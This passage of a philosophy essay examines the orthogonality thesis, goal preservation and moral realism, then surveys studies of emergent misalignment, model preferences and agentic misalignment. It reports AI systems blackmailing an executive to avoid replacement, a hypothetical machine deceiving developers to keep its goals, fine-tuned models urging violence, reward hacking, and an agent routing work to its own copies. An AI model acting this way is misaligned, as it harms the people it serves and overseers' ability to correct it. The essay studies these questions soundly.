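The machine hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares 100 paperclips with 5 and keeps the goal it has. It may understand that the other choice would be better for forests, and that it would be glad of the change afterwards. But it would already have to care about something besides paperclips to count either fact as a reason to change. People sometimes reason the same way. A father might refuse a pill that would make him happier by making him stop loving his children, even if he knew he wouldn't regret taking it.

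The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns of a better route to its final goal. It has exceptions even for final goals. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip machine and destroy every paperclip it can find, unless the paperclip machine rewrites its goal. If it obeys, the stronger machine will create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip machine works out which choice leads to more paperclips and gives up its goal. Bostrom lists four kinds of exception:

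- If others can see an agent's goals, it may gain their trust by coming to value keeping its word for its own sake.
- Others may want the agent to have different goals, and it may have reason to please them or to frustrate them.
- The agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of a goal may cost more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

In each case the change serves goals the agent already has. Marta, the trainee piano tuner, had the final goal of finding better goals.

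The argument also assumes that the agent has a fixed, explicit goal and consults it when deciding whether to change it. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This answer protects the argument by restricting it to agents that would never switch for such a reason, so the argument can't show that intelligent agents in general are like that. Häggström admits that his appeal to stable final goals is somewhat circular.

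People don't seem to have fixed final goals. Bostrom suggests that we often let our goals drift because we don't know precisely what they are, and Häggström considers it debatable whether we have final goals at all. He treats our flexibility as a symptom of confusion, whereas Müller and Cannon would call it intelligence. The arithmetic about paperclips doesn't show which view is right.

Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's goals as changing over time until they settle. The orthogonality thesis suggests that they could settle on almost any goal, while a strong form of moral realism suggests that they could settle on only one. But there might be a limited number of goals they could settle on, in which case a machine's final goal would depend on the goals it started with.

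### Agents without final goals

*After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer's 2026 essay in The Gradient, rejects the assumption that rational agents are organised around final goals. Grietzer argues that human actions are rational because they belong to practices, such as mathematics or friendship, in which doing something well tends to lead to more of it being done well. A good proof is valuable partly because it leads to more good mathematics, and Grietzer thinks it is artificial to ask which part of this a mathematician wants as a means and which for its own sake. The essay's formula for this kind of rationality is "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A kind person, for example, tries to bring about more kindness by kind means.

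Grietzer sketches a decision rule for such an agent. The rule adds two scores, one for how kind an action is and one for how much kindness the agent can expect of itself afterwards, and the second score has a lower maximum. Suppose the maximums are 10 and 3. The agent would prefer a remark that scores 7 and 3 to a slightly kinder one that scores 8 and 1, because the totals are 10 and 9. But a cruel deception that scores 1 for its own kindness can't total more than 4, however much kindness it would lead to.

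The rule affects goal preservation. Suppose a machine valued its own openness with its developers the way the paperclip machine values paperclips. It might deceive them to stop them from making it less open later. A machine that promoted openness only by open means would refuse, even if it expected to become less open as a result.

*After Orthogonality* challenges Bostrom's thesis less than its title suggests. Grietzer concedes in a footnote that one could still describe these agents as maximising expected utility, although the utility function would look unnatural. Grietzer also allows that agents which simply maximise outcomes may be a natural type, so the essay gives no reason to think a paperclip machine is impossible. Its more relevant suggestion is that training and natural selection favour self-reinforcing practices, and the argument for this is conceptual rather than experimental.

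The structure of a practice also does not ensure that it is good. Grietzer requires that acting in a certain way tend to produce more of the same, and acknowledges that some harmful ways of acting spread themselves too. In a blood feud, each revenge killing provokes another, and both families raise their sons to continue it.

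## Knowing what there is reason to do without being moved by it

Häggström's defence of the orthogonality thesis would fail, as he admits, if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and act on. A realist about reasons can turn this exception into an argument:

1. There are objective reasons for and against final ends, including moral reasons.
2. A superintelligent machine would know what they are.
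3. Anyone who knows what she has most reason to do is moved to do it.
4. So a superintelligent machine would act well.

This form of the argument comes from Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). Its premises are moral realism, moral internalism, and the claim that we can know moral truths. Häggström was testing a theory of AI goals that he and Bostrom largely share, and he called his criticisms "far from conclusive". In his later reply to Müller and Cannon, he called the conjunction of the three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and said he was sceptical of it.

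Häggström's third premise is stronger than ordinary motivational internalism, which holds that a moral judgement brings *some* motivation. He holds that an agent who knows the moral truth is compelled to act on it. Without that compulsion, the argument needs a further reason to think that the moral motive would outweigh the agent's other motives.

Häggström recommends giving the Tall Order a probability between zero and one. If a person gave it one chance in five, and was sure that a machine acting on moral truth would not harm us, she might lower her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8 per cent.

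*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom on Hume's side of this dispute, against Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that moral insight might come from the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Someone could share this hope, which concerns the second premise, and still doubt that moral insight would change what a machine did.

### Why a machine might find out

Realists often defend the second premise by comparing morality with mathematics. A machine that ran factories or predicted elections would have to know a great deal of mathematics, although nobody can see or touch a number. If it could discover such facts by reasoning, it is hard to see what would stop it from discovering that agony is bad. We can imagine a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips, but we can also imagine an otherwise brilliant machine that rejects evolution, and we don't expect superintelligent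 machines to do that.

Dung also takes a historical argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, while much of the population did neither. But many of those who left were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to see what was wrong with the regime.

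The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness. Someone with false beliefs about arithmetic will sooner or later contradict himself or make a practical error, such as building a bridge that collapses, whereas Gibbard's coherent Caligula never contradicts himself and his plans succeed. If reasoning about value only makes opinions more coherent, its conclusions will depend partly on the initial opinions, and a machine that started with strange ones could arrive at a coherent but false moral theory. Realists may reply that we can also discover new truths about value by reasoning, but they then have to explain how we do so.

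Mathematics is useful for almost any purpose, so a machine that wanted only paperclips would have a reason to learn it. To predict people, it would need to know which acts they believe are wrong, but whether those beliefs were true would make no difference to how many paperclips it made.

Bostrom suggested that even if the machine learned the truth, a strong standing desire might outweigh any motivation that came with that knowledge. One realist reply is that developers don't write desires into modern AI systems, but train them and find out afterwards what they are like. Realists add that if developers could install a desire for paperclips that firmly, they could presumably install a better one. This shows that nobody is likely to build a paperclip machine deliberately, but training might still produce a firm desire that nobody chose.

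The other answer is that reflection can overcome strong desires. People have come to reject disgust reactions that natural selection gave them, and a machine that experienced pleasure might likewise realise that pleasure was more worth producing than paperclips. But people who overcame their disgust usually had another concern to weigh against it, such as fairness, while the paperclip machine by hypothesis cares about nothing except paperclips.

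### Not knowing and not caring

Bostrom has another reply, which grants for the sake of argument that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully comprehended them would necessarily be motivated to act on them. A machine might still lack some faculty that full comprehension requires, just as Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays might lack a sensitivity to what Bostrom calls "objective reason".

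This reply is consistent, but it makes the machine worse than we are at ethical reasoning. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and Häggström observes that ethical reasoning is clearly one of them. Bostrom can fall back on the narrower definition in his paper, but he would still have to explain why a machine that predicts so well would miss these facts in particular.

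Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering questions about what it ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to do what it knows to be best. It normally has no motive to change its goal either, since that would lead to fewer paperclips. Dung acknowledges that this defence assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has. This assumption is very close to Sinhababu's principle that reasoning can't produce a desire without another desire among its premises. Nagel and McDowell rejected that principle, and a realist who agrees with them will say that Dung has assumed what he needed to show.

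One might also object that people reflect on their final goals and change them all the time. Dung answers that our final goals may be basic biological drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause, and it would be far-fetched to explain Marta's taking up piano tuning by her need for oxygen. He also answers that people and AI systems may differ in this respect, which is more plausible but leaves open what a machine that could reflect as we do would be like.

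Dung has a second reply for realists who accept strong internalism, which is motivational internalism without qualifications. A professor of moral philosophy might give wise advice and publish admired work on the ethics of killing, yet never feel the slightest inclination to follow her own conclusions. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she sincerely judges killing to be wrong. R. M. Hare would have said that she uses moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, meaning roughly what other people call wrong. Others would say that she isn't fully competent with the words. A machine could likewise announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism would imply only that the announcement was not a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

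The second reply works well against internalism understood as a claim about what to call a moral judgement. It works less well against McDowell, who thought that an unmoved person, such as the professor, has failed to see something about the situation. On his view, a machine that saw everything about the situation would be moved. To answer him, Dung would have to borrow Bostrom's suggestion and say that the machine lacks whatever faculty lets a virtuous person see what the professor doesn't. Both replies would then depend on a mind being able to lack this faculty and still do everything else superbly.

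### If helium were what mattered

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example that puts human beings in the machine's position. In it, what everyone has most reason to do is produce as much helium as possible, and future philosophers prove this. Everyone understands the proof and nobody can fault it, but people carry on with their games and love affairs exactly as before. Visiting aliens, who care about helium as everyone has reason to, are appalled.

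Carlsmith uses the example to separate two kinds of realist. An externalist thinks the story could be true, because someone can know what matters without caring about it. An internalist thinks that if we fully understood what was good about helium, it would come to seem good to us, so patient aliens could convince us. Carlsmith finds the internalist's picture more appealing and suspects that it is what many people hope for from realism. But he thinks it is very hard to explain how understanding a fact could change the motives of any creature, whatever it cared about before.

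Some people in the story might start making helium out of duty. They can't see the appeal, but they have always wanted to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be. This general desire connects their new knowledge with action. A machine would be moved by moral discoveries if it had this desire, but otherwise it would understand them without being moved, as the rest of us understand the proof about helium.

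People shown a proof that helium matters would probably conclude that it contained a mistake. A realist can say that this would be sensible, since our best evidence about what is valuable comes from what seems worth caring about on reflection, and helium doesn't. But a machine that cared only about paperclips could use the same argument to dismiss a proof that happiness matters.

### The unmoved machine on five views

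Philosophers with different theories of reasons and motivation would disagree about how to describe a machine that makes no factual mistakes and can state the reasons against killing us as well as any philosopher, but is not moved by them at all.

| View | Is such a machine possible? | Is it irrational? | Is it any less capable of achieving its goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | Yes | Yes, if it judges the reasons to be decisive and ignores them | No |
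| Strong internalism | Yes, but it does not sincerely judge that it ought to spare us | Not on this account, since it doesn't act against any judgement of its own | No |
| Internalism limited to rational agents | Yes | Yes, because a rational agent would be moved | Not necessarily |
| Kantian constitutivism | Yes, especially if it never questions its goals | Only if it is the kind of agent that the requirements bind | No |
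| Desire-based theory | Yes, but it has no reason to spare us unless sparing us serves something it wants | No | No |

Parfit and Scanlon would agree about the first row, because a machine that ignored reasons it judged decisive would be irrational even in Scanlon's narrower sense. Korsgaard could add that the machine in the fourth row is a defective agent, or hardly an agent at all, but that would give her no grounds for expecting it to make fewer paperclips.

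The answers in the last column hardly vary because none of these views is about skill at planning. Philosophers who disagree about whether the machine is irrational should still make the same prediction about what it will do. Dung concludes that anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis has to show that a mind needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. That is a claim about how minds work, and it doesn't follow from any account of what "rational" or "judgement" means.

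### Whether moral responsiveness comes with intelligence

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests that the capacity to respond well to evidence and the capacity to respond well to the ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common basis. If so, we could not easily remove the second from a highly intelligent system without seriously damaging the first.

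Part of Railton's case comes from studies of infants. A baby depends on other people, so she needs to understand them at least as much as she needs to understand physical objects. She learns that other people may want different things from her, then that they may believe different things, and eventually that they may hide what they feel. She watches how people treat one another and uses what she sees to decide whom to learn from. By the age of three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful. Railton thinks that general methods of learning, applied to a world full of people, may account for much of this development, and that an artificial system might learn similarly.

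It is doubtful that an agent who understands people will therefore care about them. Railton says that a machine could take other people's point of view without sharing their feelings, as long as it gave intrinsic weight to their goals when it evaluated its options. But a burglar who works out when the night watchman will be drowsy understands the watchman's state of mind well and gives no weight to the watchman's goals.

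Railton also appeals to psychopaths, who he says have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others. As the clinical evidence showed, the way psychologists diagnose psychopathy partly builds this link in. He acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and succeed for a long time by exploiting others, but replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is easier than building one. In trust games, where one player hands over money in the hope of getting a fair share back, Machiavellians are more likely to follow the strategy that economists call rational. There is no known human community in which most people play this way, and the communities that cooperate best do so the least. Railton compares self-driving cars that share their data, and so learn to drive safely, with cars that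 each keep their data to gain an advantage.

This is a good reason to think that a society of selfish inquirers would learn slowly, but a weaker reason to think that an intelligent machine would care about us. A thousand copies of a paperclip-making machine could share everything they learned, because they would have the same goal, and they could read what human scientists had already published. A forum post, *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, similarly argues that an agent pursuing any goal develops a kind of moral reasoning along the way, but concedes that this reasoning need only concern the steps towards the goal, which can stay fixed.

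Railton does not claim that every superintelligence would be moral, so his hypothesis is strictly compatible with Bostrom's thesis. Dung accepts this but thinks the hypothesis conflicts with the spirit of the thesis, since it implies that machines would usually acquire moral abilities as they became more intelligent. If this were true, the good news would far outweigh the bad news of a philosophical refutation of strong internalism. But studies of infants can't establish the hypothesis for machines, because infants have attachments to other people from early on, and a machine may have none.

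### How far a small motive goes

Even if knowing what is right always brought some motivation, that motivation might not be enough to protect us. Suppose a machine's knowledge that killing people is wrong makes it want to spare a city as much as it wants a million paperclips. It would go around the city if that meant making a thousand fewer paperclips, but it would dig if the iron under the city could make a billion. As the machine found more efficient ways of using iron, sparing us would mean giving up more and more paperclips, so a motive of fixed strength would protect us less.

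This result depends on the machine wanting the billionth paperclip as much as the first. People care less about an extra pound when they already have plenty of money. A machine that felt the same way about paperclips might build an enormous heap and then act on a small moral motive when deciding what to do with the rest of the world.

A realist may deny that the motive would be small, since a machine that judged the reasons against killing everyone to be overwhelming might also be overwhelmingly motivated not to do it. But people often judge that they have decisive reason to give up smoking and are only weakly motivated to do it. Realists can call this a failure of rationality, but that leaves open whether a superintelligent machine would be free of such failures.

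### Machines that are unsure of their goals

Häggström's paperclip machine is certain of its goal, but Railton suggests it may be safer to build machines with some uncertainty about the goals we give them. Such a machine would take account of evidence of harm or bias, and could stop to ask for advice.

Whether moral knowledge would affect this machine depends on which goals it thinks it might have. If it were unsure whether it was supposed to make paperclips or staples, learning that killing is wrong would not change what it does. Now suppose it is 80 per cent sure that its final goal is to make paperclips and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its goal is to do whatever is most worth doing. Demolishing a town would gain 100 units by the first goal and lose 1,000 by the second. The expected value is 80 − 200 = −120, so the machine leaves the town standing. But neither goal determines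 how many paperclips are equivalent to a given amount of worth. If the machine scaled the loss down to 200 units, the expected value would be 80 − 40 = 40, and it would demolish the town.

Moral facts could also help a machine find out what its goal was. If it aimed to do what its developers intended, and believed they were decent people, then a plan's being a moral atrocity would be strong evidence that they hadn't intended it. But the machine could learn the same thing from knowing that its developers *regarded* the plan as an atrocity, so this argument doesn't require objective reasons.

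In both cases the machine takes moral considerations into account because it has, or thinks it may have, an end that makes them relevant. A realist who wants machines to follow the moral truth could try to give them such an end rather than assume that intelligence supplies it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Moral realism and AI alignment*, encourages realists to pursue such approaches. He thinks that even people who reject realism should welcome the work, because it would bypass the philosophical disagreements and help resolve the other disagreements.

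### If machines did discover what is right

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that if moral realism is true, alignment (agreement between an AI's values and ours) could be voluntary. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove the same theorem reach the same result. She thinks that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, humans and machines have a decent chance of coming to agree about them too. Nobody would have to impose this agreement, because it would depend only on each of them being a rational agent who can discover what is right.

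Sekatskaya also emphasises that recognising an obligation does not *necessitate* meeting it, since a free agent can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that a machine that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whatever its designers wanted. If it is free to do wrong, we still need a reason to expect that it won't. Later, when she considers values that humans and machines might share without realism, she imagines a pill that would make us stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them, and says we would refuse it even for a reward. But we would refuse it because we already care about babies. A machine that started with good values might protect them for the same reason, just as a paperclip machine protects its goal, but the example gives us no reason to expect a machine that started without good values to adopt them.

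We might also dislike the results if a machine discovered the moral truth and acted on it. Sekatskaya points out that if its designers ordered it to follow mistaken values, it would be morally obliged to disobey them. She expects one such conflict to be over instructions that treat the machine as a mere tool.

Häggström recalls a more drastic possibility from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If morality requires us to maximise pleasure, a morally perfect machine would turn as much matter as it could into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us all. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the machine could use almost the whole accessible universe for this purpose but would leave the Milky Way to us. To arrange that, we would have to choose the machine's values ourselves, which Häggström notes we might be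 able to do if the full Tall Order were false. If it were true, the machine would know that the compromise was wrong and would not keep to it.

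## What trained AI systems show about capability and goals

The arguments about paperclip machines concern systems that nobody has built, but researchers can now change how real AI systems are trained and test whether their abilities and goals change together. If they can give a system worse goals without making it less capable, then capability does not determine goals in the systems people build. Researchers can also test whether a system that states the right reasons against an action refrains from it.

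These experiments bear on narrow questions, such as whether people could build a capable machine with bad goals and whether current training methods might produce one. They do not show what a fully rational agent would do. Korsgaard could say that a system with vile goals and excellent plans is not rational in her sense, and a realist could say that existing systems have not understood enough.

### Training on bad code and bad advice

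Most of the experiments use large language models, which learn to predict text before developers train them to act as helpful assistants. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on examples of one kind. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about other things, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make money quickly, or called for the end of humanity. The researchers named this effect "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class.

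Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When they asked a model fine-tuned on incorrect car advice for ten ways to make money fast, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the fine-tuning does more than weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

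Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally. But they also found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

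### Whether the skill survives

A model might give terrible advice because fine-tuning has damaged its abilities. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured ability separately. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning.

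Their score is the increase in bad answers as a share of the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 80 per cent afterwards, its rate has risen by 20 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the shift is 0.5. The tests of ability were science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction-following tasks. The table gives averages over all thirteen datasets for five of the models.

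| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B behaved much worse after fine-tuning, while its ability scores fell by less than two points. Ministral-3-14B is a less clear case, because it lost more ability and some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. (Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because its unusual design left much of the model out of reach of the fine-tuning.)

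The evidence that the models kept their skills is incomplete. Most of them gave more incoherent answers, and Domingues and colleagues excluded those answers when they scored behaviour. Their tests of ability were also short exercises. A model could still do arithmetic but lose the ability to carry out a month-long plan, which is closer to what Bostrom means by intelligence.

### Redirected goals and bundled values

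One reading of emergent misalignment favours Bostrom. Training on a few thousand examples made a helpful assistant sometimes recommend crime but left it about as good at arithmetic, so its skill can't have been what kept its earlier answers decent.

But the same experiments suggest that a designer can't always adjust a machine's goals one at a time. Betley and colleagues trained their model only to write insecure code, and its remarks about humanity changed as well. It would have been hard to use this training to make an assistant that was careless about security but kind in every other way.

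These readings are compatible, because one is about how values relate to skill and the other is about how they relate to each other. Great ability can accompany a bundle of vices or a bundle of virtues. Bundling does count against the claim that every goal is equally easy to build into a machine, and it makes training on human writing less likely to produce a machine with a single odd goal. It gives little help to philosophers who think that reason requires certain ends. To support their view, one value would have to bring another with it by providing a reason for it, and the models may instead have learned the association from stories in which people who sabotage software also despise others.

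Wang and colleagues found some support for that explanation. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million components and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening one of these, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt blocked a "persona" direction in a model's internal activity during fine-tuning on code. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Blocking a random direction left the rate at 4.4 per cent. When they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on, steering it away from the persona made the misalignment worse.

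Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a fine-tuned model takes on an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training examples in the model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. A model simply instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. Training examples written as code also produced about half as much misalignment, on average, as examples with the same content written as advice.

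The results of Domingues and colleagues also suggest that different kinds of bad behaviour are only loosely linked. Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 on deception and by less than 0.07 on every other kind. Among pairs of fine-tuned models that gave bad answers equally often on Betley's original eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour.

The new dispositions may not be firm. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first got a similar result with only 40 examples of good financial advice, and further bad advice then seemed to have little effect. But they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model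 again. Such sensitivity to the length of the examples is a reason to hesitate before describing any of this as a change of final ends.

### Preferences over five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals in models that nobody had tried to corrupt. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and made them choose the one they preferred.

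A model often answers the same question differently on different occasions, so they gave each outcome a range of utilities with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability by means of the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of numbers predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are incoherent.

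Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

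A model's preferences can be coherent without being good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the same model might deny ranking people by country. More reassuringly, larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. They were also less willing than smaller models to have their strongest preferences reversed in future, much as Bostrom and Häggström would predict. Mazeika and colleagues stress, however, that this does not show models actively resisting such changes.

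The finding of most interest to realists is that more capable models had more similar preferences, even when different companies had built them. This might look like the beginning of the agreement Sekatskaya expects, in which rational beings agree about moral truths as they agree about theorems. Mazeika and colleagues suspect instead that the preferences converged because the models learned from much the same text. That could also explain why similarity rose with capability, since more capable models would learn the text more thoroughly, including its errors. A fairer test would be to train capable models on writings from societies with very different values and see whether their preferences still converged.

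The convergence is also easy to undo. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its political leanings changed, even in situations the retraining had not covered. The ease of this change gives some reason to doubt that the model had reached its earlier preferences by reasoning well.

### Naming the objection and going ahead

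In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them access to email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. Some of them sent the threat after writing in their reasoning that blackmail would be unethical.

A model like this resembles a person who knows what he ought to do but is not moved to do it. An internalist could reply that the sentence about ethics may just be a common phrase in such reasoning, not a judgement, or that it may use "unethical" only in Hare's "inverted commas" sense. Or the judgement may have influenced the model but been outweighed by its other aims, which ordinary motivational internalism allows. One could test for such influence by deleting the sentence from the model's reasoning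 and seeing whether the model then sent the threat more often. If it didn't, it would be hard to maintain that a judgement had moved the model.

Which reply is right hardly matters to someone deciding whether to give a model access to her email. Either way, she can't conclude that the model won't blackmail anyone just because it says sensible things about blackmail.

This limits an argument in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that language models understand instructions too well to pursue them so crudely. But he was asking a model in conversation what it would do, and EVR also gave excellent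 answers when Saver and Damasio asked him about imaginary social problems.

### From small errors to catastrophe

Thorstad grants that training can produce the wrong goals. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He doubts that errors like these will ever lead to a goal whose pursuit would permanently disempower humanity. The examples mostly involve very simple systems, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He also argues that the usefulness of power for almost any purpose is not enough to show that a system would disempower humanity to get it. Money is useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about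 fairness.

Tarsney defends part of what Thorstad attacks. He models our ignorance of an agent's final goals by treating them as random, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most. He shows that such an agent will tend to seek power, on several definitions of power. He also proves that many choices can't be ranked by how much power they give until we know what the agent wants, so we often can't use the result to predict what the agent will do. We can predict more when the agent has a good chance of getting almost complete power.

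Thorstad would object that AI systems don't acquire goals at random through training. He values helping an old lady across the road far above robbing her. We can imagine those values swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. This is a good objection to arguments that merely count possible goals, but emergent misalignment makes it less reassuring about machines. GPT-4o is a complex system that had learned from an enormous range of text, yet 6,000 examples of bad code were enough to make it recommend violence. However, Betley and colleagues chose those examples because they were bad, and a model that recommends a crime in some of its answers is very different from one that patiently pursues power.

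### Whether language models have final ends

A sceptic may say that none of these systems has a final end that could be good or bad. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, living things have values of their own because they must constantly keep themselves alive, whereas a language model has only "acquired preferences" and takes its goals from its user. The model is inactive between requests and does nothing to prevent a power failure that would stop it.

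The paper also argues that knowledge and values are inseparable in such a model. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms, far too many for any computer to compare. A language model instead chooses each word according to what would plausibly come next in human writing, which depends on people's values as well as on the facts. The paper concludes that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

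This explains well why an ordinary assistant tends to give decent answers. But human writing also contains villains, and fine-tuning can make a model more likely to write like them. If a model's knowledge and values were inseparable, making Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour so much worse should have reduced its ability by more than 1.7 points. A mind needs some way to tell what is relevant, but the values that guide this judgement need not be kind.

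The claim that an end must serve self-maintenance to be someone's own is also doubtful. A hunger striker's cause does not keep him alive, and most people got many of their ends from their parents. The paper could reply that the hunger striker has a body with needs, which gives him a point of view from which things can matter. That reply may be right about whether a machine can suffer, but a machine might persistently pursue something without such a point of view.

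Philosophical theories of desire differ on what it takes for a model to want something. On Smith's account, a model wants whatever it is stably disposed to bring about. By that standard, Quinn's man who turns on radios also wants to turn them on, even though he sees nothing good in doing so. It is much harder to test whether a model sees anything good in an outcome than to test what it chooses.

Mazeika and colleagues found signs of a difference between means and ends. They described situations that could lead to a good or a bad result, one with a 70 per cent chance of the good result and another with a 20 per cent chance. The larger the model, the more closely the value it gave a situation matched the value of the likely results. The pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. Larger models therefore seem to value some things as means to others, at least in answers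 to a questionnaire.

Tarsney observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, unlike the larger systems that people build around them. Armstrong's test is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and it suits those systems better than a questionnaire does. Suppose a company uses such a system to schedule deliveries, and over several months, under different managers and contrary instructions, it keeps finding ways to send more of the work to copies of itself. By Armstrong's test, it would have a goal that none of the managers gave it. To find out whether the goal was final, the company could change the setup so that using copies no longer made deliveries faster, then see whether the system kept using them.
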